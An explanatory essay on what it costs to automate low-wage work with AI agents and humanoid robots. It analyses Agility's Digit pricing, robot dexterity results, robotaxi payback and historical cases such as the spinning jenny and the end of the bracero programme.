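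So 23% and 11% probably underestimate what firms could profitably automate today, at least where a general model is good enough. The bakery would have needed its own trained system in 2022, but may now need only a phone and a set of instructions. The spare-parts manufacturer, however, still has to supply pictures of its parts.

### Did the price of AI hold firms back?

If cost were the main obstacle to using general models, firms should use them most for the tasks that are cheapest to run. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) tested this using a million records of companies' own software calling Claude in August 2025.

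Across groups of occupations, a 1% higher cost per task went with about 3% more AI use, rather than less. Computing and mathematical tasks, for example, cost over 50% more to run than sales tasks but made up 44% of all use.

Costly tasks, such as writing software, are also the ones that Claude does well and that are worth a lot to the customer, which can explain why companies use it more for them despite the cost. When the researchers compared tasks with similar characteristics, a 1% higher cost went with 0.29% less use. By that estimate, making a task 10% cheaper would increase its use by only about 3%. They call this part of the analysis preliminary, and it compares different tasks at one moment, without observing what happens when prices fall.

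This need not contradict the computer vision studies, in which cost determines nearly everything, because the records show only what companies paid for tokens. In the vision studies, too, running the system cost little, and the engineering made it unprofitable. The records also cover only companies that had already connected Claude to their software, so the bakery would not appear in them if it found the connection too expensive and gave up.

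So the finding is good evidence that token prices were not holding back existing customers. It is weak evidence about last-mile cost, except in one respect. Appel and colleagues found that companies using Claude for complex tasks tended to give it much longer inputs. The information needed for programming is usually in one place because a company keeps its code together. To plan how to sell to an important client, Claude would need the customer records and what the sales staff know but have never written down.

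The researchers conclude that some firms may have to reorganise their data before they can use AI for complex work, which could be expensive. This is a last-mile cost that per-token prices don't include.

### What each workplace still has to pay for

Suppose a supplier has built a general agent for refund requests and wants to sell it to a small shop. The agent can already read a complaint and write a polite reply, but it doesn't have the shop's rules or access to its orders.

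The first cost is integration, or connecting the agent to the shop's order records, payment system and email. If the records are on paper or in an old program, somebody has to move them first. Staff may also have to change how they work. *Sociotechnical Misalignments in Hospital AI System Implementation*, a case study of AI in hospitals, argues that fitting a tool into local routines is probably harder than fixing its technical faults. Some suppliers now send "forward-deployed engineers" to work at the customer's site. According to a World Economic Forum article (2026), these engineers agree with the customer's experts on how to judge the system's work before anyone builds the system.

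The shop also has to decide what the agent may do and who is responsible if it pays the wrong person. It might let the agent pay refunds of up to $50 and send larger ones to the manager. MIT Sloan (2026) describes research by Kate Kellogg on an AI agent in health care, where questions like these were among five large pieces of work beyond the model itself. A mistaken refund does much less harm than a mistaken diagnosis, and Kellogg expects a lighter version of this work to be enough in fields such as retail. That would make low-return tasks cheaper to automate.

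The shop also has to handle exceptions, such as a customer who paid half with a gift card or an order that arrived in two parcels. It has to find these cases, write rules for the common ones and send the rest to a person. Firms that already use agents seem to rely heavily on people for this. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 74% of the systems depended mainly on people to judge their work. Reliability was the developers' biggest problem.

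In the refund example, the firm with 1,000 requests a year saved about $4,380 a year, so it needed 11 years to recover the $50,000 set-up cost. If a shared service cut that cost to $10,000, the firm would recover it in a little over two years.

The firm would also have to pay for upkeep, because its rules and software change. In the IBM project, yearly upkeep cost about 14% of the original build. At the same rate, a $10,000 set-up would need $1,400 a year, and the firm would recover its money in about three and a half years. A $20,000 set-up would need $2,800 a year and take nearly 13 years to pay back. Both vision studies expect a system to last five years, so the set-up has to cost less than about $13,000 for the firm to recover its money in that time.

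## What does a robot body add to the cost?

A supplier can write a refund agent once and sell it to a thousand shops, but to sell towel-folding to a thousand laundries it has to build a thousand robots, which wear out and can each work in only one place at a time.

More customers do not spread this cost, because more work takes more robots. A million full-time workers put in about 2.1 billion hours a year. Covering those hours would take about 335,000 robots, each working 6,200 hours a year at a person's speed. At $200,000 each, they would cost $67 billion, about seven times Anthropic's total spending in 2025, and their owners would have to replace them when they wore out.

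### What a Digit costs its buyer

Customers had little public information about the cost of a humanoid robot until September 2026. Agility Robotics is an Oregon company whose two-legged robot, Digit, carries plastic bins around warehouses. It plans to go public by merging with a listed shell company, and US law required it to first publish a document about its business, known as an S-4.

*Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) gives the prices in that filing. The next version of the robot, Digit v5, will cost about $200,000, plus $20,000 for installation and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Over the five years that Agility expects a robot to last, that comes to about $400,000, or $80,000 a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed the same price for the robot in 2023, but installation, software and maintenance double the total.

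Agility compares this with a worker who costs $30.50 an hour, and it expects that cost to rise by 5% a year. According to 虎嗅网's *一台人形机器人，到底要工作多久才能回本？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, Agility plans for each Digit to work 120 hours a week, or about 31,000 hours in five years. The same hours of human work would cost about $1.1 million, so the customer would save about $670,000.

To check this, it helps to write down what an hour of human-equivalent work from a robot costs:

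**[ (K/Y + M) / H + s × w ] / q**

where

- K is the price of the robot plus installation;
- Y is the number of years it lasts;
- M is the yearly charge for software and maintenance;
- H is the number of productive hours it works in a year;
- s is the human supervision it needs, in hours per robot hour;
- w is the fully loaded wage;
- q is its output per hour as a share of a person's.

If the robot needs no supervision and works as fast as a person, the formula reduces to $80,000 / H. The table shows the results for three schedules, and for a robot that gets only half as much done as a person. The payback time is $220,000 divided by the net annual savings (wages saved minus the $36,000 charge).

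| Hours a year | Cost per hour, full output | Cost per hour, half output | Payback, full output | Payback, half output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (one shift) | $40 | $80 | 8.8 years | never |
| 4,000 (two shifts) | $20 | $40 | 2.6 years | 8.8 years |
| 6,200 (Agility's plan) | $13 | $26 | 1.4 years | 3.8 years |

On one shift, the robot wears out long before it pays for itself. If wages rise by 5% a year, as Agility assumes, the payback time falls from 8.8 years to about six and a half, which is still longer than the robot lasts.

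Agility tells investors that a customer recovers the purchase price in 1.1 years. It divides the robot's $200,000 price by about $190,000 of wages saved in the first year, leaving out installation and the yearly charge. Including them gives 1.4 years, which would still be an excellent investment. The estimate depends much more on the assumption that the robot works 120 hours a week.

### How many hours can a robot work?

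At a wage of $30.50 an hour, a Digit has to work about 2,620 hours a year, or 50 hours a week, to break even. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Minevich, 2026) gives 2,700 hours because it rounds the wage down to $30. If the robot does half as much work in an hour as a person, the threshold doubles to about 5,250 hours a year, or 100 hours a week. This is a realistic possibility, since Minevich cites an estimate by the bank JPMorgan that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one worker.

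Three other assumptions in Agility's comparison favour the robot, starting with the wage. The investor Santosh Sankar calculates that a US warehouse worker costs between $24 and $28 an hour, including benefits or agency fees (Sankar (2026), in *Agility Robotics*). At $26, the break-even point rises to about 3,080 hours a year.

The five-year life is also uncertain. In 2025 Agility wrote down the value of its robots and other equipment by $2.8 million, which Sankar reads as a sign that older Digits went out of use early. A robot that lasted three years would cost about $109,000 a year and would have to work nearly 3,600 hours a year to match the worker's cost of $30.50 an hour.

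The comparison also leaves out financing costs. A customer who borrows the $220,000 at 12%, the rate Sankar assumes for lending to Agility, pays about $97,000 a year in total instead of $80,000 and breaks even at about 3,180 hours. Agility also rents out Digit robots for $8,500 a month each, plus $25,000 for installation. Renting one costs $535,000 over five years, about a third more than buying it without a loan, but the customer can return the robot at the end of the contract. Sankar thinks customers who run only one shift will do so.

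No customer has yet shown that a humanoid can keep up such a schedule for years. Agility's robots had worked more than 65,000 hours at nine sites by the time of the filing, roughly the combined planned working lives of two robots. As 虎嗅网 points out, no company has published the price, productive hours, human interventions and savings for any single project.

Many workplaces could not use a robot for 120 hours a week even if it never broke down. Agility's plan implies a utilisation (the share of available hours in which a machine does productive work) of about 71% of all the hours in a year. A warehouse that ships parcels through the night could use a robot that much, but a restaurant is busy at lunch and dinner, and a school kitchen closes for the summer.

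In the bakery example, five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and together cost about $348,000 with benefits. If a future robot could do all of a baker's work at a baker's speed for $80,000 a year, two robots could replace all five bakers for $160,000, as long as the work could be spread through the day and night. But if all the bread has to come out of the oven before the shop opens, the bakery would need five robots at once, and their $400,000 cost would be higher than the bakers'.

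A robot that could do only one of the bakery's tasks would cost even more per hour of work. Checking ingredients takes the five bakers about 620 hours a year together, so a robot that did nothing else would cost almost $130 an hour. This is the best economic argument for general-purpose robots. A machine that can also wash trays and sweep the floor spreads its cost over more hours of work, so the case for using robots on small, occasional tasks depends on how many different tasks each robot can do.

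### Why estimates run from $2 to more than $35 an hour

Minevich lists three estimates of the hourly cost of a humanoid robot: about $2 from the consulting firm Roland Berger, $10 to $12 from JPMorgan, and more than $35 from reports on early industrial use.

Roland Berger's $2 an hour covers electricity, software, network connections and scheduled maintenance, but not the robot. Agility's own costs are close to that. The company expects to spend about $15,000 a year on software and maintenance for each Digit, or $2.42 an hour on the planned schedule. The customer pays $36,000 a year for that service, or $5.81 an hour. Buying and installing the robot adds $7.10, for a total of about $13 an hour, or $40 if the robot works only one shift. The hourly cost therefore depends on who is paying, what they count and how many hours the robot works.

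A cheaper robot can reach JPMorgan's range without working nights. In an example from Minevich, a $90,000 machine that works 2,000 hours a year for five years costs $9 an hour, or about $12 with maintenance and other expenses. If it works only 1,000 hours a year, the hardware alone costs $18 an hour.

Roland Berger's estimate is useful to someone who already owns a robot, because the purchase price is then a sunk cost. A warehouse with a Digit sitting idle on Sunday could sensibly have it sort empty boxes for $3 an hour. But a robot wears out, so part of the purchase price depends on use. A robot good for 31,000 hours loses about $6.50 of its $200,000 price for every hour it works, if wear rather than age determines how long it lasts.

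### Will robots get cheaper?

Agility charges much more for its robots than it expects to spend building them. Sankar reports that the parts for one Digit cost about $150,000 at launch, and that the company aims to cut this to $75,000 when it builds 1,000 robots a year and $30,000 at 10,000. Installation costs Agility $15,000 per robot, and five years of service cost $75,000. The table shows these totals divided by the hours worked, without profit, research or office costs.

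| Cost of building one robot | Agility's total cost over five years | Per hour, one shift | Per hour, two shifts | Per hour, 31,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $240,000 | $24.00 | $12.00 | $7.74 |
| $75,000 | $165,000 | $16.50 | $8.25 | $5.32 |
| $30,000 | $120,000 | $12.00 | $6.00 | $3.87 |

The cheapest robot on the longest schedule would cost $3.87 an hour, less than almost any worker in a rich country but more than the $3 worker in the refund example. On one shift it would cost $12 an hour, below the $17.21 average for US leisure and hospitality staff. If it did half as much work per hour as a person, replacing an hour of human work would cost $24, and the hotel or restaurant would keep its staff.

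Building the robot accounts for only a quarter of the $120,000 in the bottom row. Most of the rest is service, so cheaper parts can't reduce the total much further unless maintenance also gets cheaper.

It may also take a long time to reach the cost in that row. Agility plans to have about 800 Digit v5 robots working in 2027, 7,000 in 2030 and up to 25,000 in 2035. Adding 18,000 robots after 2030 and replacing the 7,000 that wear out would mean building about 5,000 a year on average, half the rate at which it expects the cost to fall to $30,000. Larger producers could reach that cost sooner, and Agility would then have to match their prices or lose customers.

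For now, Agility's production costs are high. In 2025 it had sales of $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million, and the direct cost of what it sold was about 2.5 times its revenue. It sold five robots to one of its own investors for $210,000 each, which accounts for more than half of the year's sales.

Agility also cites more than $300 million in orders. GeekWire reports that they come from one undisclosed customer, which signed a three-year contract for 1,000 robots, and that payment depends on Agility reaching certain milestones. Agility will own the robots and rent them out, so it needs about $150 million to build them before it collects the rent. It is also giving the customer the right to buy its shares as the robots arrive, so the customer effectively pays less than $8,500 a month for each robot.

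### Can robots learn to use their hands?

These calculations hold only if the robot can do the work. Carrying bins is an easy case because the bins are all alike and have handles. Much low-paid physical work, such as making beds, picking fruit or dressing an elderly patient, involves soft or fragile things that look different each time.

Rodney Brooks has spent decades building robots, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of two-armed factory robots. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, written in autumn 2025, he argues that humanoid companies are training their robots on the wrong data. Figure and Tesla had announced that their robots would learn mainly from videos of people at work. Brooks compares this with speech recognition, image labelling and text generation, where learning from huge amounts of data has succeeded. In each area, engineers first turned the raw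 signal into a form that keeps what matters to people. They could do this because people had long been recording sound, pictures and writing to send to each other.

Nobody has a comparable way to record touch. The palm side of a human hand has about 17,000 pressure-sensitive receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip, and muscles and tendons also sense force. A video shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press or when an object starts to slip.

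Brooks illustrates the problem with an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she took about four times as long, although she could still see well and had lit matches all her life. A robot that took four times as long as a person would cost about $52 per hour of human-equivalent work, even on Agility's busiest schedule.

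Brooks concluded that humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years from making a profit. Brooks also has a stake in the question, having founded, with others, a company that makes warehouse robots on wheels. Readers raised several objections below the essay, and Brooks answered some of them.

One reader pointed to Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that Stenger moves very differently from other people, and that factory workers constantly do things she cannot, such as reaching into a space they can't see and picking out the right object. This reply is a fair answer to the claim that robots will do everything people can do. It is less convincing about cheap work in general, because an employer needs only a robot that can do enough tasks to be kept in use, which is a much lower standard.

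Another reader suggested that robots could use signals people can't sense, such as infrared or ultrasound, in place of touch. Brooks did not object, and said the criticism applied only to learning from ordinary cameras. These sensors would add to the price of the robot, and they would have to survive years of gripping and knocking against things. Brooks notes that nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use, which is why most factory robots still have two flat fingers or a suction cup.

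A third reader asked why a robot should have to match human speed when it can work day and night at a half or a third of the pace. Brooks answered that speed was not the issue, because current methods would not learn the tasks at all. By the formula, a Digit on the planned schedule costs about $26 per hour of human-equivalent work at half speed, less than a worker's $30.50. At a third of human speed, it costs about $39, which is more.

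The best objection came from a reader who pointed out that sceptics once thought machines could never master language without experiencing the things words refer to, yet language models did. Enough video might make up for the lack of touch in the same way. But the reader also noted that language models learned from the whole internet, and there is no comparable body of data on hand movements.

### What robots managed in 2026

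Brooks's view can now be checked against results from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which released one family of robot models in July 2026 and a stronger one in November. For the July release, Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that a humanoid with five-fingered hands unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in only 36% of the time. It tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts and handled a ziplock bag successfully in 40%. Google DeepMind described this sort of work as still challenging.

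The newer model, introduced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) on 10 November, did much better than its predecessor on some tasks. According to *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, success at closing a toolbox lid rose from 0% to 93%, at taking down a hanging cup and setting it on a table from 29% to 75%, and at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush from 0% to 52%. Across more than 200 tasks, the new model was 20% to 30% faster.

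The test closest to paid work took place on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, took metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line would need them. It succeeded 96% of the time. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that the company did not give the length of the trial, the number of attempts or the speed of the line.

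These results count against Brooks's strongest claim, that robots trained by current methods won't learn such tasks at all. Progress was rapid, and one model succeeded 93% of the time at a task its predecessor never completed. The results are weaker evidence against the forecast that humanoids won't be profitable for ten years, because picking up rigid metal brackets needs less touch than lighting a match, and a robot can succeed 96% of the time and still be slow.

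### Teaching a robot a new job

If each new task needs a lot of training, general-purpose robots will be no cheaper for small jobs than the vision system was for the bakery. A person usually trains the robot by steering it by remote control through one short activity, hundreds of times. The roboticist Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, describes activities of 10 to 30 seconds. Three hundred recordings of 30 seconds each total only two and a half hours, so the recording itself is cheap.

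The amount of data needed to move a model to a different machine has also fallen. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in July that the version of its model that runs on the robot could adapt to an entirely new robot body with a few hours of data. In *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, 宋 (2026) reports that Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said a few weeks of extra training greatly improved the model's performance, and that performance dropped little when the robot moved to the real Mercedes-Benz lines.

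虎嗅网 reports that the Chinese company Robotera (星动纪元) put six robots in a China Post sorting centre in Shenzhen, where each at first handled about 100 parcels an hour, compared with about 600 in tests at the company's Beijing office. The lighting in Shenzhen was dim and full of reflections, soft bags were mixed with boxes, and the robots sometimes lost their connection or froze.

Engineers stayed on site from November 2025, training the model by day and watching the robots by night. The rate reached 900 parcels an hour in March and 1,200 by the end of May, as fast as the centre's most skilled workers.

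The company has not published what those six months cost, but suppose it was $300,000. Spread over six robots, that is $50,000 each, or a quarter of the price of a Digit. By the end of May the company had more than a hundred robots in over ten sorting centres, and if the lessons from Shenzhen carried over to all of them, the cost would fall to about $3,000 each. Parcel sorting is a good task for spreading the cost this way because China has a great many parcels and its sorting centres resemble one another. Engineers who taught a robot its way around one hotel's linen cupboards could reuse little of that work elsewhere.

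### Mistakes, minders and fences

A 96% success rate would be excellent for a language model writing reports, because a person can simply discard the failures, but on a production line someone has to go and fix each one.

Figure, a Californian robot company, had a humanoid loading sheet-metal parts at BMW's factory in South Carolina. It moved more than 90,000 parts in just over 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour. If a robot working at that pace got 4% of its parts wrong, and a person needed five minutes to fix each one, the corrections would take about 14 minutes in every hour. At $30.50 an hour for the person's time, that would add $7.30 to the hourly cost of a Digit on the planned schedule, raising it from $13 to about $20. With 1% of parts wrong, the extra cost would be $1.80 an hour. Figure's target at BMW was to place more than 99% of parts correctly in each shift, with nobody having to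 pause or reset the robot.

This assumes that mistakes only waste time. If a missing bracket stops the line, everyone on it has to wait, and one stoppage can cost more than the robot saves in wages in a day.

The formula gives the most supervision a robot can need and still break even. A Digit that works the planned schedule at a person's speed can take up 35 minutes of a worker's time every hour. At half speed, the limit is under five minutes, so the robot has to work almost entirely on its own, with each supervisor looking after at least 13 robots.

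Safety can also add to the cost. A walking robot stays upright by putting a lot of energy into its legs, and when it falls, that energy goes into whatever is nearby. Brooks calculates that doubling a robot's height multiplies the energy by at least eight, which is why small humanoids seem harmless and full-sized ones are not. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized humanoid when it is walking. Employers have mostly dealt with this danger by fencing robots off. But fences take up floor space and require rearranging the work, which weakens the main selling point of a humanoid, that it fits into a workplace built for people.

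A commenter who apparently works for Agility replied that industrial robots normally work in fenced areas, and that the company had a 24-month plan for a robot that could safely leave them. Brooks was doubtful. The upcoming Digit v5 has safety systems meant to let it operate beside people without barriers, and its customers will soon see whether those systems work.

### Self-driving taxis

Taxis are a useful comparison because companies have spent billions of dollars on replacing drivers who earn a modest hourly wage. They also have an advantage over humanoids because passengers pay for the car with or without a human driver, so the robot body adds only the cost of sensors and computers.

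Suppose a company spends $10 billion to develop a self-driving system and wants to recover it in five years, ignoring interest. A human driver costs $25 an hour, or about $1.67 a mile at an average of 15 miles an hour. The extra equipment costs $100,000 per car and lasts for five years of 5,000 hours each, so it adds $4 an hour. That leaves a saving of $21 an hour, or $1.40 a mile, before paying anyone to monitor the cars.

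Driverless cars still need such people. When Brooks wrote his essay, every driverless service had staff who monitored the cars remotely and occasionally intervened, and Tesla also put a safety operator in the front passenger seat. Another reader of the essay added that Tesla used remote operators too, and that none of the companies was very open about how much the remote operators did. The table assumes that remote workers cost $25 an hour, the same as drivers.

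| Cars per remote worker | Cost of remote staff per driving hour | Saving per driving hour | Cars needed to recover $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25.00 | a loss of $4.00 | never |
| 2 | $12.50 | $8.50 | 47,000 |
| 5 | $5.00 | $16.00 | 25,000 |
| 20 | $1.25 | $19.75 | 20,000 |

Going from one car per remote worker to five makes the business possible, but going from five to twenty changes little. After that, putting more cars on the road matters far more to the company than reducing staff.

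A fleet of 25,000 cars would do the work of about 60,000 full-time drivers. That is a large fleet, but driving is one of the most common jobs in the world and is much the same from city to city, so a company can hope to recover even $10 billion from it. The number of cars needed to recover that money rises quickly as wages fall. If drivers and remote workers cost $8 an hour and each remote worker watched five cars, the company would save only $2.40 an hour on each car and would need about 167,000 cars.

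## Have low wages kept machines out before?

In the taxi example, the company needed 25,000 cars to recover its money where drivers cost $25 an hour and 167,000 where they cost $8. In the refund example, replacing a clerk who cost $3 an hour was not worthwhile at any volume of work. Both examples are invented, but economists have also studied what real employers did when labour was cheap. They have argued most about a spinning machine from the 1760s.

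### The spinning jenny

Before the spinning jenny, women in Britain, France and India spun cotton at home on a wheel that made one thread at a time. The jenny, which the Lancashire weaver James Hargreaves developed in the mid-1760s, turned a row of spindles from a single wheel. Britain had about 20,000 jennies by 1788. France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all of them in factories that received state aid. The French knew about the machine. A government inspector had sent his son to Lancashire to get one in 1771, and officials had tried to popularise it.

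The economic historian Robert Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, explains the difference by comparing the price of a jenny with spinners' pay. A 24-spindle jenny for home use cost about 70 shillings (840 pence) in England, where a full day's spinning earned 6¼ pence. In France it cost 140 livres (2,800 sous), and a day's spinning earned 9 sous. An English spinner had to work 134 full days to earn the price of a jenny, and a French spinner 311.

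Allen calculates the return on buying one by solving this equation for r:

**J = Σ (w × L − m) / (1 + r)ᵗ**, summed over t = 1 to 10,

where

- J is the price of the jenny, which lasts ten years;
- w is a spinner's pay for a full day;
- L is the number of days of work the jenny saves in a year;
- m is the yearly cost of maintenance, 10% of the price;
- r is the rate of return.

Most spinners had children, housework or farm work to attend to, so Allen assumes that they spun for the equivalent of 100 full days a year. If a jenny tripled output per hour, it saved about 67 of those days. The English spinner saved 417 pence a year and spent 84 on maintenance, a return of 38% on the 840 pence she paid for the jenny. The French spinner saved 600 sous a year and spent 280 on maintenance, a return of 2.5%.

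Other investments at the time paid about 15%, so the jenny was a good investment in England and a poor one in France. For India, the return was −5.2%, so the spinner never got all her money back. Allen calls the Indian figures conjectural because they use an estimated price for the jenny and assume that women earned half a male labourer's wage.

These figures are often read as a story about wages, but the price of the machine mattered more. At the exchange rate of the time, the French spinner earned 28% less than the English one, while the jenny cost two thirds more in France. With French wages and the English price, the return would have been about 22%, which is well above the benchmark. With English wages and the French price, it would have been just under 15%. (Both prices are rough, because Allen found prices only for larger workshop jennies and halved them.)

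The distinction matters for AI because a firm in Manila can usually buy tokens at the same price as a firm in Manchester. The wage gap between the two cities is much wider than the one between France and England in the 1780s, but the firm in Manila doesn't also have to pay more for the machine.

### Did the jenny really lose money in France?

Allen's calculation assumes that a spinner who bought a jenny made the same amount of yarn as before, finishing her year's work in 33 days and leaving the machine idle for the rest of the year. Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, consider this implausible, because women bought jennies to earn more and could have rented out a machine they weren't using. If the spinner keeps working 100 days a year and sells three times as much yarn, the return rises to 139% in England and 54% in France, making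 the jenny a good investment in both countries.

Whether the spinning jenny looks like a good purchase depends on how many hours its owner used it, just as a humanoid robot's value depends on whether it works one shift or three.

Allen first answered that spinners probably had a target level of consumption and would work less once they reached it. In *Spinning their Wheels*, Allen (2018) accepts that constant hours are more realistic, but says that the jenny was still profitable only in England once the calculation includes related work. The jenny did not clean the raw cotton, comb it into loose strands (carding) or wind the finished yarn (reeling), so somebody still had to do these tasks.

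By Allen's figures, a pound of yarn took one day of spinning and 1.07 days of other work. The jenny cut the spinning to a third of a day, so the total fell from 2.07 days to 1.40. A woman who did every step herself could make only 48% more yarn in the same time with a jenny. The last row of the table applies these figures to the same prices and wages.

| What the spinner does with a jenny | Return in England | Return in France |
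|---|---|---|
| Makes the same amount of yarn in a third of the time | 38% | 2.5% |
| Spins for as long as before and sells three times as much | 139% | 54% |
| Works as long as before, but has to card and reel too | about 22% | negative; she recovers about half the price |

The last row supports Allen, but the French result would look better if the spinner could hand the carding to a child or a neighbour who earned less than she did. Gragnolati and colleagues explain the slow French uptake differently in *The Spinning Jenny and the Guillotine*. They argue that a jenny paid only if its owner could sell enough extra yarn to cover the upfront cost, and that for some time only England had enough demand. If they are right, the obstacle was too little volume, as it was for the bakery with five bakers, and cheap labour was at most part of the problem.

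### How much did spinners earn?

A second dispute is about whether English spinners were well paid. Humphries and Schneider (2019), in *Spinning the industrial revolution*, found no "high wage economy" in records of hand spinners' earnings. Their follow-up, *Losing the Thread*, uses 4,283 observations of daily pay. Around 1750, the vast majority were below 8 pence, Allen's figure for a full day's work in that period.

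Humphries and Schneider also argue that daily pay is the wrong measure. Yarn merchants paid by the pound, so it made no difference to them whether a spinner took one day or two. If expensive labour had prompted the jenny's invention, pay per pound should have been rising in the years before it, but they find no such rise.

Allen replies that Humphries and Schneider's records don't show how many hours each woman worked. If a typical spinner worked 40% of full time, she earned 3.2 pence a day, close to the averages they found after 1730. Allen adds that many of their productivity records come from spinning schools and poor relief, where the workers were beginners or people who could not support themselves. Humphries and Schneider answer that these places imposed long hours and rewarded output, and that many spinners who worked for merchants were poor too. They also cite tests that Thomas Jefferson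 made with experienced enslaved spinners, who produced about half a pound of cotton yarn a day, while Allen assumes a pound a day.

The return depends heavily on spinners' pay. If an English spinner earned 4 pence for a full day instead of 6¼, the 38% return in Allen's original calculation would fall to about 17%, barely above the benchmark. French spinners may also have earned less than Allen assumes, and Humphries and Schneider point out that nobody has compared the two countries using records of actual payments to French spinners.

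So the jenny is weaker evidence that cheap labour kept machines out than the contrast between 38% and 2.5% suggests. Allen's method still seems right, since a spinner deciding whether to buy a jenny had to compare its price with the value of her time. But it is uncertain whether the result of that comparison differed enough between the two countries to explain why one had 20,000 jennies and the other had 900.

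### What happened when the cheap workers left

A better test would take cheap workers away from only some employers. The United States did roughly this at the end of 1964, when it ended the bracero programme, under which Mexican labourers did seasonal work on American farms. Officials hoped this would force farmers to hire more Americans and pay them more.

Almost half a million workers lost access to these jobs. Braceros had made up about 11% of seasonal farm labour, but some states had depended on them heavily and others had used none. Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel compared farm wages and employment in these groups of states before and after 1964. If the braceros had been holding down pay, wages should have risen faster in the states that lost the most workers than in the others.

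According to NBER's 2017 research summary, *The Effects of Excluding Low-Skill Foreign Workers*, ending the bracero programme, which had brought Mexican workers to US farms, had "little measurable effect" on domestic farm workers. Employers adopted more labour-saving technology instead. In California, growers of tomatoes for canning switched almost completely to mechanical harvesters within about five years. Where no suitable machine existed, growers in the affected states tended to grow less of the crop.

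The study is good evidence that cheap workers had kept available machines off some farms. It is also evidence against the view that scarce labour must raise wages, because a grower who can buy a harvester will not pay pickers much more than the harvester costs. But the speed of the change depended on the machine already existing. Engineers and plant breeders had spent years developing the tomato harvester before growers lost their workers.

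### Minimum wages and routine jobs

A rise in the minimum wage is a milder version of the same test, because it makes low-paid workers more expensive without removing them. Lordan and Neumark (2018), in *People versus machines*, used US survey data from 1980 to 2015 to see what happened to workers with no more than a high-school education after such rises. They counted a job as automatable if it was in the top third for routine work, meaning repeated steps that follow clear rules.

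About 30% of these workers' jobs were automatable. When a state raised its minimum wage by 10%, that share fell by 0.31 percentage points. In manufacturing, it fell by 0.73 points from a base of 41%. The estimates for construction, wholesale, retail, finance and public administration were small and not statistically significant, even though supermarket self-checkouts are one of the paper's examples of machines replacing people.

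Some groups were affected more than average. The share of automatable jobs fell by 0.78 percentage points for women and hardly changed for men. In manufacturing, the fall was largest among workers aged 40 or over. Those in automatable jobs there were also more likely to be out of work the following year.

Lordan and Neumark did not observe any machines, and their data would look the same if a routine job disappeared because a factory closed or moved abroad. Even if machines account for the whole effect, it is small. Employers respond to the price of cheap labour, but a 10% change leaves nearly all of the work unchanged, at least within the year or two that the study can measure. The bracero case was different because farms lost the workers altogether.

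### When the cheap worker is abroad

An American firm can hire someone in the Philippines or India for much of today's office work, so AI has to be cheaper than that person, not just cheaper than an American, for the firm to choose it. Gartner made this comparison in January 2026, when it forecast that AI would cost over $3 per query by 2030, more than many offshore agents.

If a query takes a person 15 minutes, a worker paid $12 an hour costs $3 per query. An AI that also cost $3 per query would be half as expensive as the $24-an-hour worker in the refund example and four times as expensive as the $3-an-hour one.

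Patrick Quinlan, a Gartner analyst, says that "full automation will be prohibitively expensive for most organizations". Gartner blames harder queries, the end of subsidised prices, the rising cost of data centres and the need for expensive specialists. It also expects the volume of work for human agents to rise by 30% by 2028 because of laws that guarantee customers the right to talk to a person.

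The forecast is hard to reconcile with Gartner's other prediction, that the cost of running a large model will fall by more than 90% between 2025 and 2030. If a query needed 50 cents of computing in 2025, the same computing would cost less than 5 cents in 2030. To reach $3 on computing alone, the query would have to use more than 60 times as much computing. Gartner estimates that agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens as chatbots, so at least half of the $3 would have to cover suppliers' profits, engineers, and people who take over when the AI fails.

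AI could cost more than offshore human agents in customer service. In Clark's article for the trade site CMSWire, *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?*, several people who sell or run customer-service systems agree that monitoring, integration and human back-up make AI more expensive than its token price suggests. But Matt Nalley, who works for an outsourcing company, expects AI to be "almost always" cheaper for simple, repetitive queries. This is the article's most telling objection, because his employer sells human agents. Clark adds that the usual offshore figure of under $3 often leaves out managers, training, quality checks and the cost of replacing staff who leave. That figure may also cover only easy queries, in which case Gartner is comparing the cost of AI on hard queries with the cost of people on easy ones.

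### Cashiers on a screen

Low-paid workers abroad have started doing jobs that seem to require being in the shop. The economist Alex Tabarrok described shops where the cashier appears by video from a country such as the Philippines and earns much less than a local would. He had also seen AI cashiers, and feared they would outcompete the Filipino ones, leaving "the worst of all worlds, AIs doing low-productivity work".

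Replacing remote cashiers with AI could be a bad outcome even if every shop that switches makes money. Suppose a local cashier costs $17 an hour, a remote one $5 and an AI $4. Moving the job abroad saves the shop $12 an hour, and replacing the remote cashier with the AI saves only $1 more. If the remote cashier's next-best job pays $2 an hour, the shop will still switch to gain $1 an hour, even though she loses $3.

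In Jabberwocking's *AI is going to replace low-wage workers*, the blogger Kevin Drum replied that AI would be confined to low-productivity work only in the short run, and that bloggers and university professors were at risk too. He agreed that low-paid workers would lose their jobs early, including about 3 million cashiers in the United States. This answers the complaint that AI will be good only for low-paid work, but the cashier in the Philippines would still lose her job sooner under both Drum's forecast and Tabarrok's.

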